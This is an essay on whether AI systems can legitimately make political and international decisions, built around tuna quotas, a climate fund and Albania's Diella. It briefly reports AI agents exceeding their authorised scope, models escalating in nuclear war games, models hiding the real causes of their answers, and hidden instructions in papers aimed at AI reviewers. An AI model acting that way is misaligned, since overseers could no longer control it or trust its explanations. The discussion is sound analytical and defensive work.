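One objection to letting a machine decide comes from Aristotle, who thought people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active now. This reply seems right for tuna catch limits, since hardly any citizens have helped to set them.

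Another objection is that people won't accept a government in which they have no part. Sætra would let them choose the goals and have the machine choose only the means. Citizens would be equally free to join the debate about values and "equally deprived of participation in policy formation." But equality is not enough, since a dictator also deprives all subjects equally. It is also hard to separate goals from means. The tuna system might save the stock either by closing one state's waters, which would eliminate 2,000 jobs in a single region, or by cutting every fleet slightly, which would eliminate 5,000 jobs across ten states. The agreed goal doesn't determine which is better. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. He suggests letting the public help design the algorithms, as in WeBuildAI, a project that made a food donation service more efficient and made its results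 seem fairer to people.

Sætra concedes less to the objection that machines lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect human well-being. He replies that this rule would forbid self-driving cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine with no morals can't be corrupted. The comparison with brakes is weak, because all drivers want their brakes to work, while states disagree about how to share fish stocks. Sætra thinks the real issue is who is accountable for the machine's decisions.

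He would deal with a lack of transparency by judging the system on its results, much as politicians rely on economists whose methods they can't follow. For accountability, he would hold the producers legally responsible or set up a human council to supervise the system. The whole scheme would also require that people keep control of society's basic goals, and that there be controls and a backup in case the system fails. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models that had learned from normal behaviour.

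Sætra's conditions are harder to meet between states. A country usually has a parliament or a government that can set goals for a machine. The world's nearest equivalent is the UN General Assembly, whose members disagree about many of the goals and whose resolutions mostly don't bind them. The states in the tuna example could meet the conditions only because they already wanted the same thing.

Sætra is more cautious elsewhere. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he writes that looking for technological solutions to democracy's problems might be futile. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says every society has some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out."

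### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring that right from their knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation and still have no right to perform it without consent.

Danaher sets out the argument Estlund wants to block: some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and some people are better at recognising those outcomes, so decisions are more legitimate if those people make them. Estlund rejects the conclusion because he thinks authority must be justifiable to the people under it in terms they can reasonably accept, and they may reasonably distrust the proposed experts. For example, giving more votes to graduates would favour the social groups that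 most graduates come from, along with any biases those groups share.

States could distrust an AI expert on similar grounds. One state might admit that the tuna system has an excellent record but object that the company behind it is based in a rival fishing nation. Another might worry that the record covers only ordinary years, and that the system would fail if the sea warmed quickly.

Someone who agrees with Raz could reply that the surgeon is a special case, because people have an unusually strong claim to control their own bodies. The tuna are different, since whatever one fleet takes is no longer there for the other nine. This is a good argument that someone should have authority over the catch, but it doesn't show that the authority should go to whoever knows most. The states could give the job to a committee that they all trusted more, even if it made slightly worse decisions.

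Having the system explain its decisions would not answer Estlund's objection, because explaining a decision doesn't give an expert the right to make it. It would help more if the states appointed the system by treaty and could dismiss it. Its authority would then come from them, and its ability would only be their reason for choosing it. Estlund's question would then be whether the governments had the right to make that choice for the people who live by fishing.

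### Reasons that people can assess

Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens could endorse. His idea of public reason was that those in power should be able to justify their decisions on the most basic questions with reasons that citizens can assess whatever their religion or philosophy.

AI systems could fail this test in two ways, which Rost calls opacity and incomprehensibility. An opaque system works in ways that people could understand if they had access and the right tools. His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its developer kept its workings secret for commercial reasons. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required warnings about its limitations. An incomprehensible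 system would be a more serious problem, because people could not follow its reasoning even with full access.

Danaher mainly worries that people will gradually lose their understanding of public decisions. He uses the word algocracy for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, even if people still formally make them. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book might sit beside a kettle. The workers understand the system's purpose but can't find anything without the software. He argues that legitimate decisions require people to participate in and understand them, so a government that relies more and more on such systems puts its legitimacy at risk. He thinks people need to be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, but don't need to know every detail.

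Danaher doubts that having a person review each decision is a sufficient remedy. If only a few specialists can understand the system, everyone else has to rely on them, which brings back Estlund's problem of rule by experts. Reviewers may also approve whatever they see. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that officials in Poland questioned less than 1 percent of the recommendations of an AI system that helped allocate resources to raise employment. That figure doesn't show whether the recommendations were very good or the officials hardly reviewed them.

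Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI system to interpret the official one, much as each delegation might bring its own assistant to a negotiation. But most people couldn't build their own and would have to trust whoever did. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which can find tax evaders that officials miss and, if carefully designed, might be less biased than officials. He thinks these gains have to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

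Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not wrong in itself. Opacity makes human government illegitimate because it leads the government to violate people's rights and its duties to them. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties in the same sense, so he thinks critics need another reason to call its rule illegitimate. But some government has to put the algorithm in charge, and that government still has duties. If a fisherman has a right to know why his season closed early, his government still has a duty to tell him when a machine made the decision.

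An AI system that explained its decisions well could satisfy much of what Rawls and Danaher ask for. A language model can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way, which makes it harder to predict what the model will do next. But public reason depends mostly on whether the reasons given are good, and people can judge that without knowing how the model reached its answer, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

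Some agreements are also hard to find but easy to check. If a treaty has 30 clauses and each has two versions, there are more than a billion possible treaties. No delegation could compare them all, but each could read the one that an AI mediator recommends and decide whether to accept it. Rost argues that an AI system restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose the advantage it was meant to bring. This seems too strong for such decisions, but it is more convincing for long forecasts. If the system predicted that giving up a harbour now would prevent a war in twenty years, through thousands of events that nobody could trace, the delegations could only trust the prediction or refuse to act on it.

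The power to remove the system is of limited help here. People who can't assess its decisions have to judge it only by its results, and by the time those are clear, it may be too late to undo any damage.

### Domination by a benevolent AI

Philosophers in the republican tradition, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is used. A slave whose kind owner lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the owner could stop him at any time.

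Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks a pet's position is bad even if its owner is kind. He therefore thinks researchers who try to make AI friendly are working on the wrong problem, because friendliness doesn't change who has the power.

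Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit thinks a good government need not dominate its citizens. They can contest its decisions and remove it, so it has to take account of their interests. Sparrow argues that people could not do this with a superintelligent AI, because it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. An AI that consulted people and did what they asked could stop doing so. Even an AI that never wanted to harm anyone would leave people depending on what it wanted. They would be free only if it could not act against them at all. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and fears that an AI with a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong about those interests. He concludes that if research could lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it.

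One objection is that this definition of freedom is too demanding. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has pointed out that a large enough group of citizens could always join together and dominate the rest, so by this standard nobody is ever free. A republican could answer that domination comes in degrees, and that a single agent nobody can resist is much worse than a majority that might form one day. People might also accept some loss of freedom to avoid a catastrophe. Sparrow allows that they might sometimes be right to do so, though he wants them to see it as a threat and not a promise.

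Explanations don't meet the republican objection, because people are still subject to a master who explains every order. A real power to remove the AI meets it at least partly. The tuna system can't block its dismissal if the ten states vote for it. But the voting rule affects who dominates whom. If dismissal takes seven votes, any four states that do well under the system can keep it in place even if the other six want to dismiss it. If one vote is enough, each state can threaten to end the arrangement whenever it dislikes a decision. Pettit's view would also require a way to challenge a particular catch limit without dismissing the whole system.

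### What depends on an extreme gap in ability

In a preprint, Rost argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that rulers and ruled can think in roughly comparable ways. He tests this assumption by applying six requirements first to existing institutions and then to an imagined AI system far more capable than any human institution. He makes the case fairly favourable. The system tries to do its job, it has a limited mandate that people must renew periodically, and the law lets them override it or shut it down. The system has to meet all six requirements.

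| Requirement | Existing case | Problem with a far more capable AI | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Sentencing software | People can't follow its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its account of itself | Depends on current technology |
| Corrigibility (people can correct it or shut it down) | Roman dictators | It could resist | Depends on current technology, though this is disputed |
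| Non-domination | European Commission | People may have the right to override it but not the ability | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success leads people to widen its mandate | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

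Four of the six failures are structural, meaning they would arise under any design. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of them. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another, so that one failure would not bring down everything. The other two need new theory, because philosophers have not worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons, or for people to contest the decisions of a system so much more capable than they are.

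Rost also argues that an extreme gap would make separate safeguards fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. If three independent checks each miss one bad decision in ten, all three will miss the same one only one time in a thousand. But if every check depends on the same ability to understand the system, all three could miss it one time in ten.

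The argument is partly circular. Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so it is not surprising that they fail. A related charge is that he guaranteed a negative result by taking his requirements from democratic theory. He answers by showing that existing institutions do well on some of the requirements and badly on others. This is a fair defence of the requirements, but it can't show that any real system will reach such a gap. He also concedes that the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem if the AI turned out to be opaque but not incomprehensible.

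The other objections depend much less on an extreme gap in ability. Estlund's applies to any expert, including a human one. Danaher's can apply to software as simple as a warehouse program. Sparrow's requires an AI that people can't remove, but that AI need not be superintelligent. For example, if the ten states closed their fisheries institutes to save money, they might keep the legal right to dismiss the tuna system but have no one left who could do its work. Subsidiarity can also fail at modest levels of ability. States pleased with the tuna limits may hand over squid next, then port inspections, with a proper vote each time.

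### Global institutions that are already weakly democratic

Most of these theories describe a state and its citizens. Global institutions already fall short of their standards, so an AI system could also fall short and be no worse than what it replaced. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global institutions. They thought state consent was not enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also thought global democracy was not feasible in the near future and that people could not wait for it.

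Under their standard, therefore, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. The institution should not violate the most basic human rights, should bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and should act in line with its stated goals. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it and to challenge its goals.

An AI system that set tuna limits under a treaty could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard. There would be a strong case that it brings benefits, and any democratic member could withdraw its consent. But it would do badly if its developer kept its workings secret, because outsiders could not judge it properly, or if its decisions contradicted its published principles. The standard gives good results more weight than Estlund does, since an institution can lose legitimacy if a feasible alternative would clearly do better. If the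 AI system would clearly do better than the states' own yearly meeting, the states might have to justify keeping the decision for that meeting.

Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, give more weight to procedure. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and argue that a focus on good and bad outcomes can miss this requirement. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties needed for legitimacy, and that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would reduce legitimacy.

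The two views differ most over what to do while global democracy remains out of reach. On Erman and Furendal's assumption, the Security Council is probably undemocratic too, since five of its members hold a veto. Giving its decisions to an AI system would then replace one undemocratic body with another. Buchanan and Keohane would ask whether the new arrangement did more good and was at least as open to challenge. Danaher cautions that existing flaws do not excuse adding worse ones. States could also reform the Council instead of replacing it with an AI system.

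A fisherman in a democracy has only an indirect say over the catch. He helps elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate with one of ten votes. Letting an AI decide would add one more step to that chain. If his government doesn't hold free elections, he has no say with or without the AI, though his country might still gain something. A small island state that larger fleets can bully every year is already dominated, in Pettit's sense, and an AI system that no large state controlled could leave it freer.

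Even democracies that share strong institutions find it hard to contest decisions made above them. Rost describes a rule that gives the EU's national parliaments eight weeks to object that a draft law covers a matter member states should decide. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep the draft anyway. In 2012 objections from twelve parliaments passed that threshold for the first time, over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said its reason was a lack of support among governments. Rost also cites the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's view that the EU's legitimacy depends almost entirely on its results, which makes it fragile when people dispute those results. The tuna system's legitimacy would be fragile in the same way after its first bad year.

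### What the public would accept

Many people seem willing to give AI political power, but opinion varies widely between countries. In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would like to reduce the number of seats in their national parliament and give those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Among the Europeans surveyed, 51 percent were in favour.

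| Country | Answer of the majority |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |

With about 250 people per country, each figure could easily be off by six points, so opinion in Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia could be evenly split. The survey was also done before most people had used a chatbot. Some respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians more than trust in machines. Opinion also differs within countries, and *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* links these differences to people's political views.

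Public support would not by itself give an AI system the right to rule, just as it does not give a dictator that right, but it would affect whether people obeyed. A global system would need cooperation from countries where most people reject the idea. The survey also asked only about national parliaments, and a Spaniard who would replace some Spanish politicians with an AI might not support one that could overrule Spain.

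## How delegation goes wrong and what limits can be set

Suppose the climate fund's board votes, by its proper procedure, to let an AI system choose which applications to fund. The vote may give the system a right to decide, but it can't ensure that the system decides well. Anyone who delegates takes this risk, including a parliament that sets up a benefits agency. With an AI system, the board would have to guard against five failures in particular. The system might pursue a measure instead of the goal, officials might approve whatever it recommended, or the same mistake might recur wherever institutions used the same model. Interested states might also manipulate what the system reads, and the people who run it might control the result.

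### A measure in place of the goal

The fund exists to help people recover from disasters, but nobody can observe recovery on the day of an award. The board would have to give the system something it can estimate from an application, such as how many homes a project will make safe per million dollars. Every such estimate contains some error. If the errors have nothing to do with the projects' real merits, and both follow a bell curve, then

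expected real advantage = measured advantage × V_real / (V_real + V_error)

where V_real and V_error are the variances of the merits and the errors, which describe how widely each is spread. If the two are equal, a project that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. A system that picks the top 20 of 200 applications will therefore tend to pick projects with inflated scores.

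The measure can also differ systematically from the goal. Raising the floors of houses on a flood plain may make more homes count as "safe" per dollar than moving a village uphill, but a larger flood could still reach the raised homes. A system that searches thousands of possible project designs is more likely than an official who compares three to find one that scores well without meeting the goal.

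Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They let one large scoring model stand for what people really want, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then selected answers that the imitations rated highly. The imitations' ratings kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply took the best of many answers, the true score followed the curve

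true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the quality of the imitation. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at α/β, so moving twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. The "true" score also came from a model, so the experiment can't show where the peak would be for human welfare.

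AI systems that can act may also pursue a target in ways nobody approved. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their authorised scope.

The fund's best protection is to check results against something the system does not try to maximize. Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites two years later, including those the system refused to fund, and ask whether people had recovered. The visits are expensive, and by the time they reveal a problem, the fund will have made several more rounds of grants.

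### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Relying on a measure of success can be especially dangerous in war, where winning an exchange may not bring a country closer to what it wants. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports the best-known early test. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, even from the quiet start, and it was hard to predict when. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without post-training was the most violent. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these results are mainly of historical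 interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear-armed states through 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

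At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Accidents built into the game, which made an action more severe than the model had chosen, occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the rules. In games without a deadline it was restrained and never won, but when it knew which turn would be the last, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the games.

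There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict what a model would do in a real crisis. A game with a winner rewards boldness, and nobody dies in it. The models learned about nuclear crises partly from novels and strategic theory, in which escalation is common. Payne's models also played only one another, so the results can't show whether human players would have been more careful in the same game. However, a model advising in a real crisis would also learn about it by reading text, so games and real events may look more alike to a model than to a general.

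The deadline result may be the most useful for governments, because a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Before relying on a crisis adviser, officials could vary the deadline, the stakes and the wording of the goal, and reject any model whose advice changed this much, though these tests would not show how a model behaves under conditions they hadn't thought to try.

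### Officials who approve what they see

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a human will make the final decision. This helps only if the human notices mistakes. Polish officials questioned fewer than 1 percent of one system's recommendations, so they may not have been checking for mistakes.

Medicine provides better evidence, because researchers can plant errors in cases where they know the correct answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still dropped from 82 percent with correct suggestions to 45 percent with wrong ones.

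Suppose the fund's officials behaved like the inexperienced radiologists, and the system was right about 90 of every 100 applications. The officials would correct 2 of its 10 mistakes and overrule 18 of its 90 correct decisions. The final decisions would be right 74 times in 100, so the fund would do better with no review. The rates for grants could be very different, but a board can't assume that adding human review makes decisions safer.

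In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more readily than a human adviser. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype of an ethnic minority, though the civil servants did not show this pattern. If the fund's officials showed it, they might accept a model's unfavourable judgement of a distrusted country and question its favourable ones.

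Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they record their own view before they see the system's. The fund could also plant applications with known faults and count how many each reviewer finds, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Both methods take time the AI system was supposed to save, and they work only for faults that someone already knows how to recognise.

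### One mistake made everywhere

A fault in a model affects every institution that uses it, while a biased official affects only the cases they handle. Suppose good applicants apply to three climate funds, each of which wrongly refuses one in five of them. If the funds' mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one good applicant in 125. If the funds share a model that always gives the same answer, all three refuse one in five. The funds make the same number of mistakes on average either way, but with a shared model the mistakes all fall on the same applicants.

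Using different companies' models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Their developers probably used much of the same text, and some train their models partly on other models' output.

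A fund that wants independent opinions should therefore measure how often the models make the same mistakes instead of counting the companies that supply them. It could test candidate models on a few hundred old applications whose results it now knows, and choose a combination that rarely fails on the same ones. A somewhat less accurate model could be the best addition if it makes different mistakes. But old applications can't reveal a fault that appears only with a new kind of disaster.

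### Applicants who write for the machine

States have manipulated the data behind international decisions, or had officials do it for them, without using AI. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, a ranking of countries' business rules, after finding irregularities in the figures for four countries. Outside investigators concluded that staff had changed data under pressure, and that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th.

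Using a language model creates a new way to manipulate decisions, because the model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers from 14 institutions with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, written in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss. A ministry could hide the same kind of instruction in the annex to a flood report.

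A state can also try to influence a model by filling the web with text that developers and search tools may collect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33 percent of their answers to its test questions. Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later found a rate of about 5 percent, and thought the chatbots mostly cited the network when they could find little else on a subject. If so, chatbots would be most likely to repeat false claims about small countries, since few other sources cover them.

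The fund can remove hidden text by converting every application to plain visible text before giving it to a model. Ordinary exaggeration is harder to prevent. The fund could compare damage claims with satellite images and rainfall records, and audit some of them on the ground. If a government inflates its claim by USD 4 million and faces a one in five chance of an audit, it expects to gain 3.2 million from lying (0.8 × 4), so only a penalty above 16 million would deter it (0.2 × 16 = 3.2). Few boards would take 16 million from a country that had just lost its harvest. More frequent audits would allow a smaller penalty, but they would use money meant for victims.

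### Diella and the people who run it

Albania is the best-known example of how much depends on an AI system's operator. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions through which governments choose contractors. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his claim that this would make tenders "100% free of corruption" and noted that the government gave no details of human supervision.

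Diella was then an assistant on e-Albania, the state's public services website, where it helped people obtain official documents. On 18 September parliament approved a government that included it as minister of state for artificial intelligence. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) describes the recorded speech the government played to parliament, in which the avatar claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests and promised decisions free of favouritism.

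Diella's planned role soon shrank from making decisions to advising on them. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who helped design Diella, said it would help draft the terms of a tender, assess the criteria for bidders and estimate the maximum price. He said responsibility would always remain with the human who accepts its suggestions. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama later said Albania was not giving Diella final decisions.

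Even that role was still unclear a year later. According to ABC Color, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. There is no public evidence so far that Diella has decided any tender.

Diella belongs to AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, which built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, according to the journalist Nicole Anliker. In December 2025 prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the two of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors have also ordered the seizure of more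 than EUR 40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. By August 2026 they had charged both officials but indicted neither.

IntelliNews says Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. But the allegations show why using software with no relatives to favour does little to prevent favouritism. The people who run a procurement system do have relatives, and they can change its instructions, decide what data it receives and see a bid before the deadline.

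An honest operator might not be enough either if someone rigs a tender before it reaches the system. In November 2026 prosecutors sent a former deputy prime minister and 27 other defendants to trial in a separate case over contracts worth about EUR 400 million. According to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial*, they allege that officials tailored the requirements to firms chosen in advance. The defendants are presumed innocent. If officials tailored a tender this way, an AI system scoring it could treat every bid alike and still give the contract to the favoured firm, because no other firm would qualify. Diella could do more good by drafting fair requirements than by scoring bids.

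Albania also hasn't settled who would be legally responsible for Diella's mistakes. The government never named anyone, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could hold some AI systems liable directly, much as maritime law lets a court seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. The proposal is mainly for systems whose owners nobody can find. Diella has a known owner and no budget of its own, so making it liable would leave victims with nothing to collect and could protect the officials who run it.

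On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* explains that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a file on every business. The files should spare firms some paperwork, though an error in one could hurt a firm in every tender it enters. Manual checks would help find such errors if the people checking can see the file as well as the result.

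A climate fund could protect itself by dividing control. The board would approve the instructions, a separate body would run the software, and a third would keep the records. The board could publish a digital fingerprint of the model and its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Delegations with their own copy could then rerun past decisions to check for the same results. This would catch an operator who secretly changed the instructions, but not three bodies that colluded or an operator who removed a page from an application before entering it into the system. Dividing control would also delay urgent repairs, since several bodies would have to approve them.

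### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long dealt with agents that know more than they do and may have different aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law controls public agencies and asks what this suggests for AI. He writes about using AI to help regulate AI, but most of his points also apply to a fund that gives out money.

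Caputo thinks delegation makes sense when the agent is more competent and the one delegating would neglect its own work by trying to do everything. The US Congress would have to rebuild itself to do what its agencies do, and would then be worse at representing people. Congress must still give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit if it wants to delegate a major question.

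Some matters may be unsuitable for delegation. Caputo thinks humans might have to design or closely supervise the rules for some of them, such as the thresholds at which an AI risk becomes critical and the military use of autonomous AI. In other cases, a system could do the research and propose a rule, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. He also discusses a 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. Likewise, an AI system should not decide what its own mandate covers.

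Procedure can partly make up for the overseers' lack of expertise. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave reasons. Those reasons must be the ones it acted on, not a justification invented later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments, which gives them local knowledge and some legitimacy.

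The requirement for an intelligible principle is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating it in only one year, 1935, and has accepted phrases as vague as "in the public interest." A fund that told an AI system to award grants "fairly" would meet that standard and still leave the system to choose between dollars lost and people displaced. American agencies also answer to courts that can order them to produce documents, but a fund that belongs to nearly 200 states has no such court unless those states create one.

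The rule about true reasons is difficult for language models. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's workings, or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, could give people a better guarantee of true reasons than they get from human agencies. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the written reasoning by adding hints to questions and checking whether models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but a fund would have to test this before treating a model's written explanation as its real reason.

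### Central banks and international courts

Central banks show how a narrow mandate can work. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and the Bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Politicians choose the goal and delegate the means, much as Sætra proposed for AI.

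This arrangement depends on a goal that everyone can measure. The British statistics office publishes inflation every month, so the public soon learns if the central bank has missed its target. A village's recovery from a hurricane may take ten years, and people can disagree about whether it has happened. An AI system that handed out climate money would therefore be harder to hold to its target than a central bank.

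The power to remove an agent protects people from domination, but it also lets powerful people put pressure on the agent. Governments protect central bank governors' jobs because a politician facing an election may want lower interest rates than the economy can sustain. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022, though energy prices and other policies also contributed. If donor governments could rewrite an AI system's instructions whenever they disliked an award, the fund would gain little by delegating.

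International courts offer an example for disputes in which nobody can measure success. The International Court of Justice must give reasons for its judgments, and judges who disagree can publish their own opinions. A state that has no judge of its nationality on the bench can choose one for the case. A party also has ten years to ask the Court to revise a judgment if it discovers a decisive fact that nobody knew at the time. A fund could adopt all of these rules. Using several models could also produce something like dissenting opinions, showing disagreement that would be hidden by a single model's confident answer.

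The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body shows how states can disable a court without abolishing it. Its members served four-year terms, and every member state had to agree to each appointment. The United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its mandate, blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. A government that loses a trade dispute can now avoid a binding result by appealing to a body that can't hear the case.

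### A climate fund with limits

Suppose the board of the loss and damage fund lets an AI system award USD 40 million in one round of small grants, with 100 applications and enough money to fund 20. The board could set six limits: a narrow mandate, published criteria, reasons for every decision, an appeal to humans, several independently built models and an expiry date.

A narrow mandate might cap each grant at USD 2 million. The board would still decide which countries are eligible and whether to approve any project that moves people from their homes. Even if every award were a mistake, the fund could lose no more than USD 40 million. But a sea wall that costs USD 9 million would be outside the mandate, and a ministry might divide it into five applications to get under the cap. Someone would have to judge whether the five applications were for a single project. The cap also would not improve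 the system's choices within it.

Publishing the criteria lets applicants object to a formula before it is used to judge their applications. It also favors governments that can afford consultants to tailor their applications to the formula. The board could reduce this advantage by publishing the criteria and their weights but keeping secret which figures it will audit. A published formula can still be wrong, for example if it counts financial losses but ignores displaced people.

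A reason given by software is more useful than one given by a board, because staff can test it. If the system refuses an application and gives a missing damage estimate as the reason, staff can add a reasonable estimate and run the application again several times. If the system still refuses, the missing estimate was probably not the real reason. The test takes time, and it may miss a refusal that had several causes. It also can't catch a decision made for the stated reason but based on a false report.

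With 80 refusals, a human appeals panel could easily have too much work. If 30 applicants appealed and each case took two working days, the panel would need 12 weeks. The fund would also have to hold back money for successful appeals, and a reserve of USD 4 million would pay for only two grants at the cap. Successful applicants won't appeal against an award that is too generous, so the panel should also examine a random sample of approvals. Appeals work only if people are free to make them. Prosecutors in the Albanian case suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders.

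Three independently built models could vote on each application. If each is wrong about 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each model's errors are instead on applications that mislead all three, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, so voting reduces the error rate by 4.2 percentage points rather than 7.2.

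The board could also send every split vote to a human, who would review about 27 of the 100 applications if the models' errors were independent and about 14 if half were shared. In the second case, the models would still agree on a wrong answer for about five of the applications. The fund would have to pay for three systems, and none of them could correct a mistake in evidence they all read.

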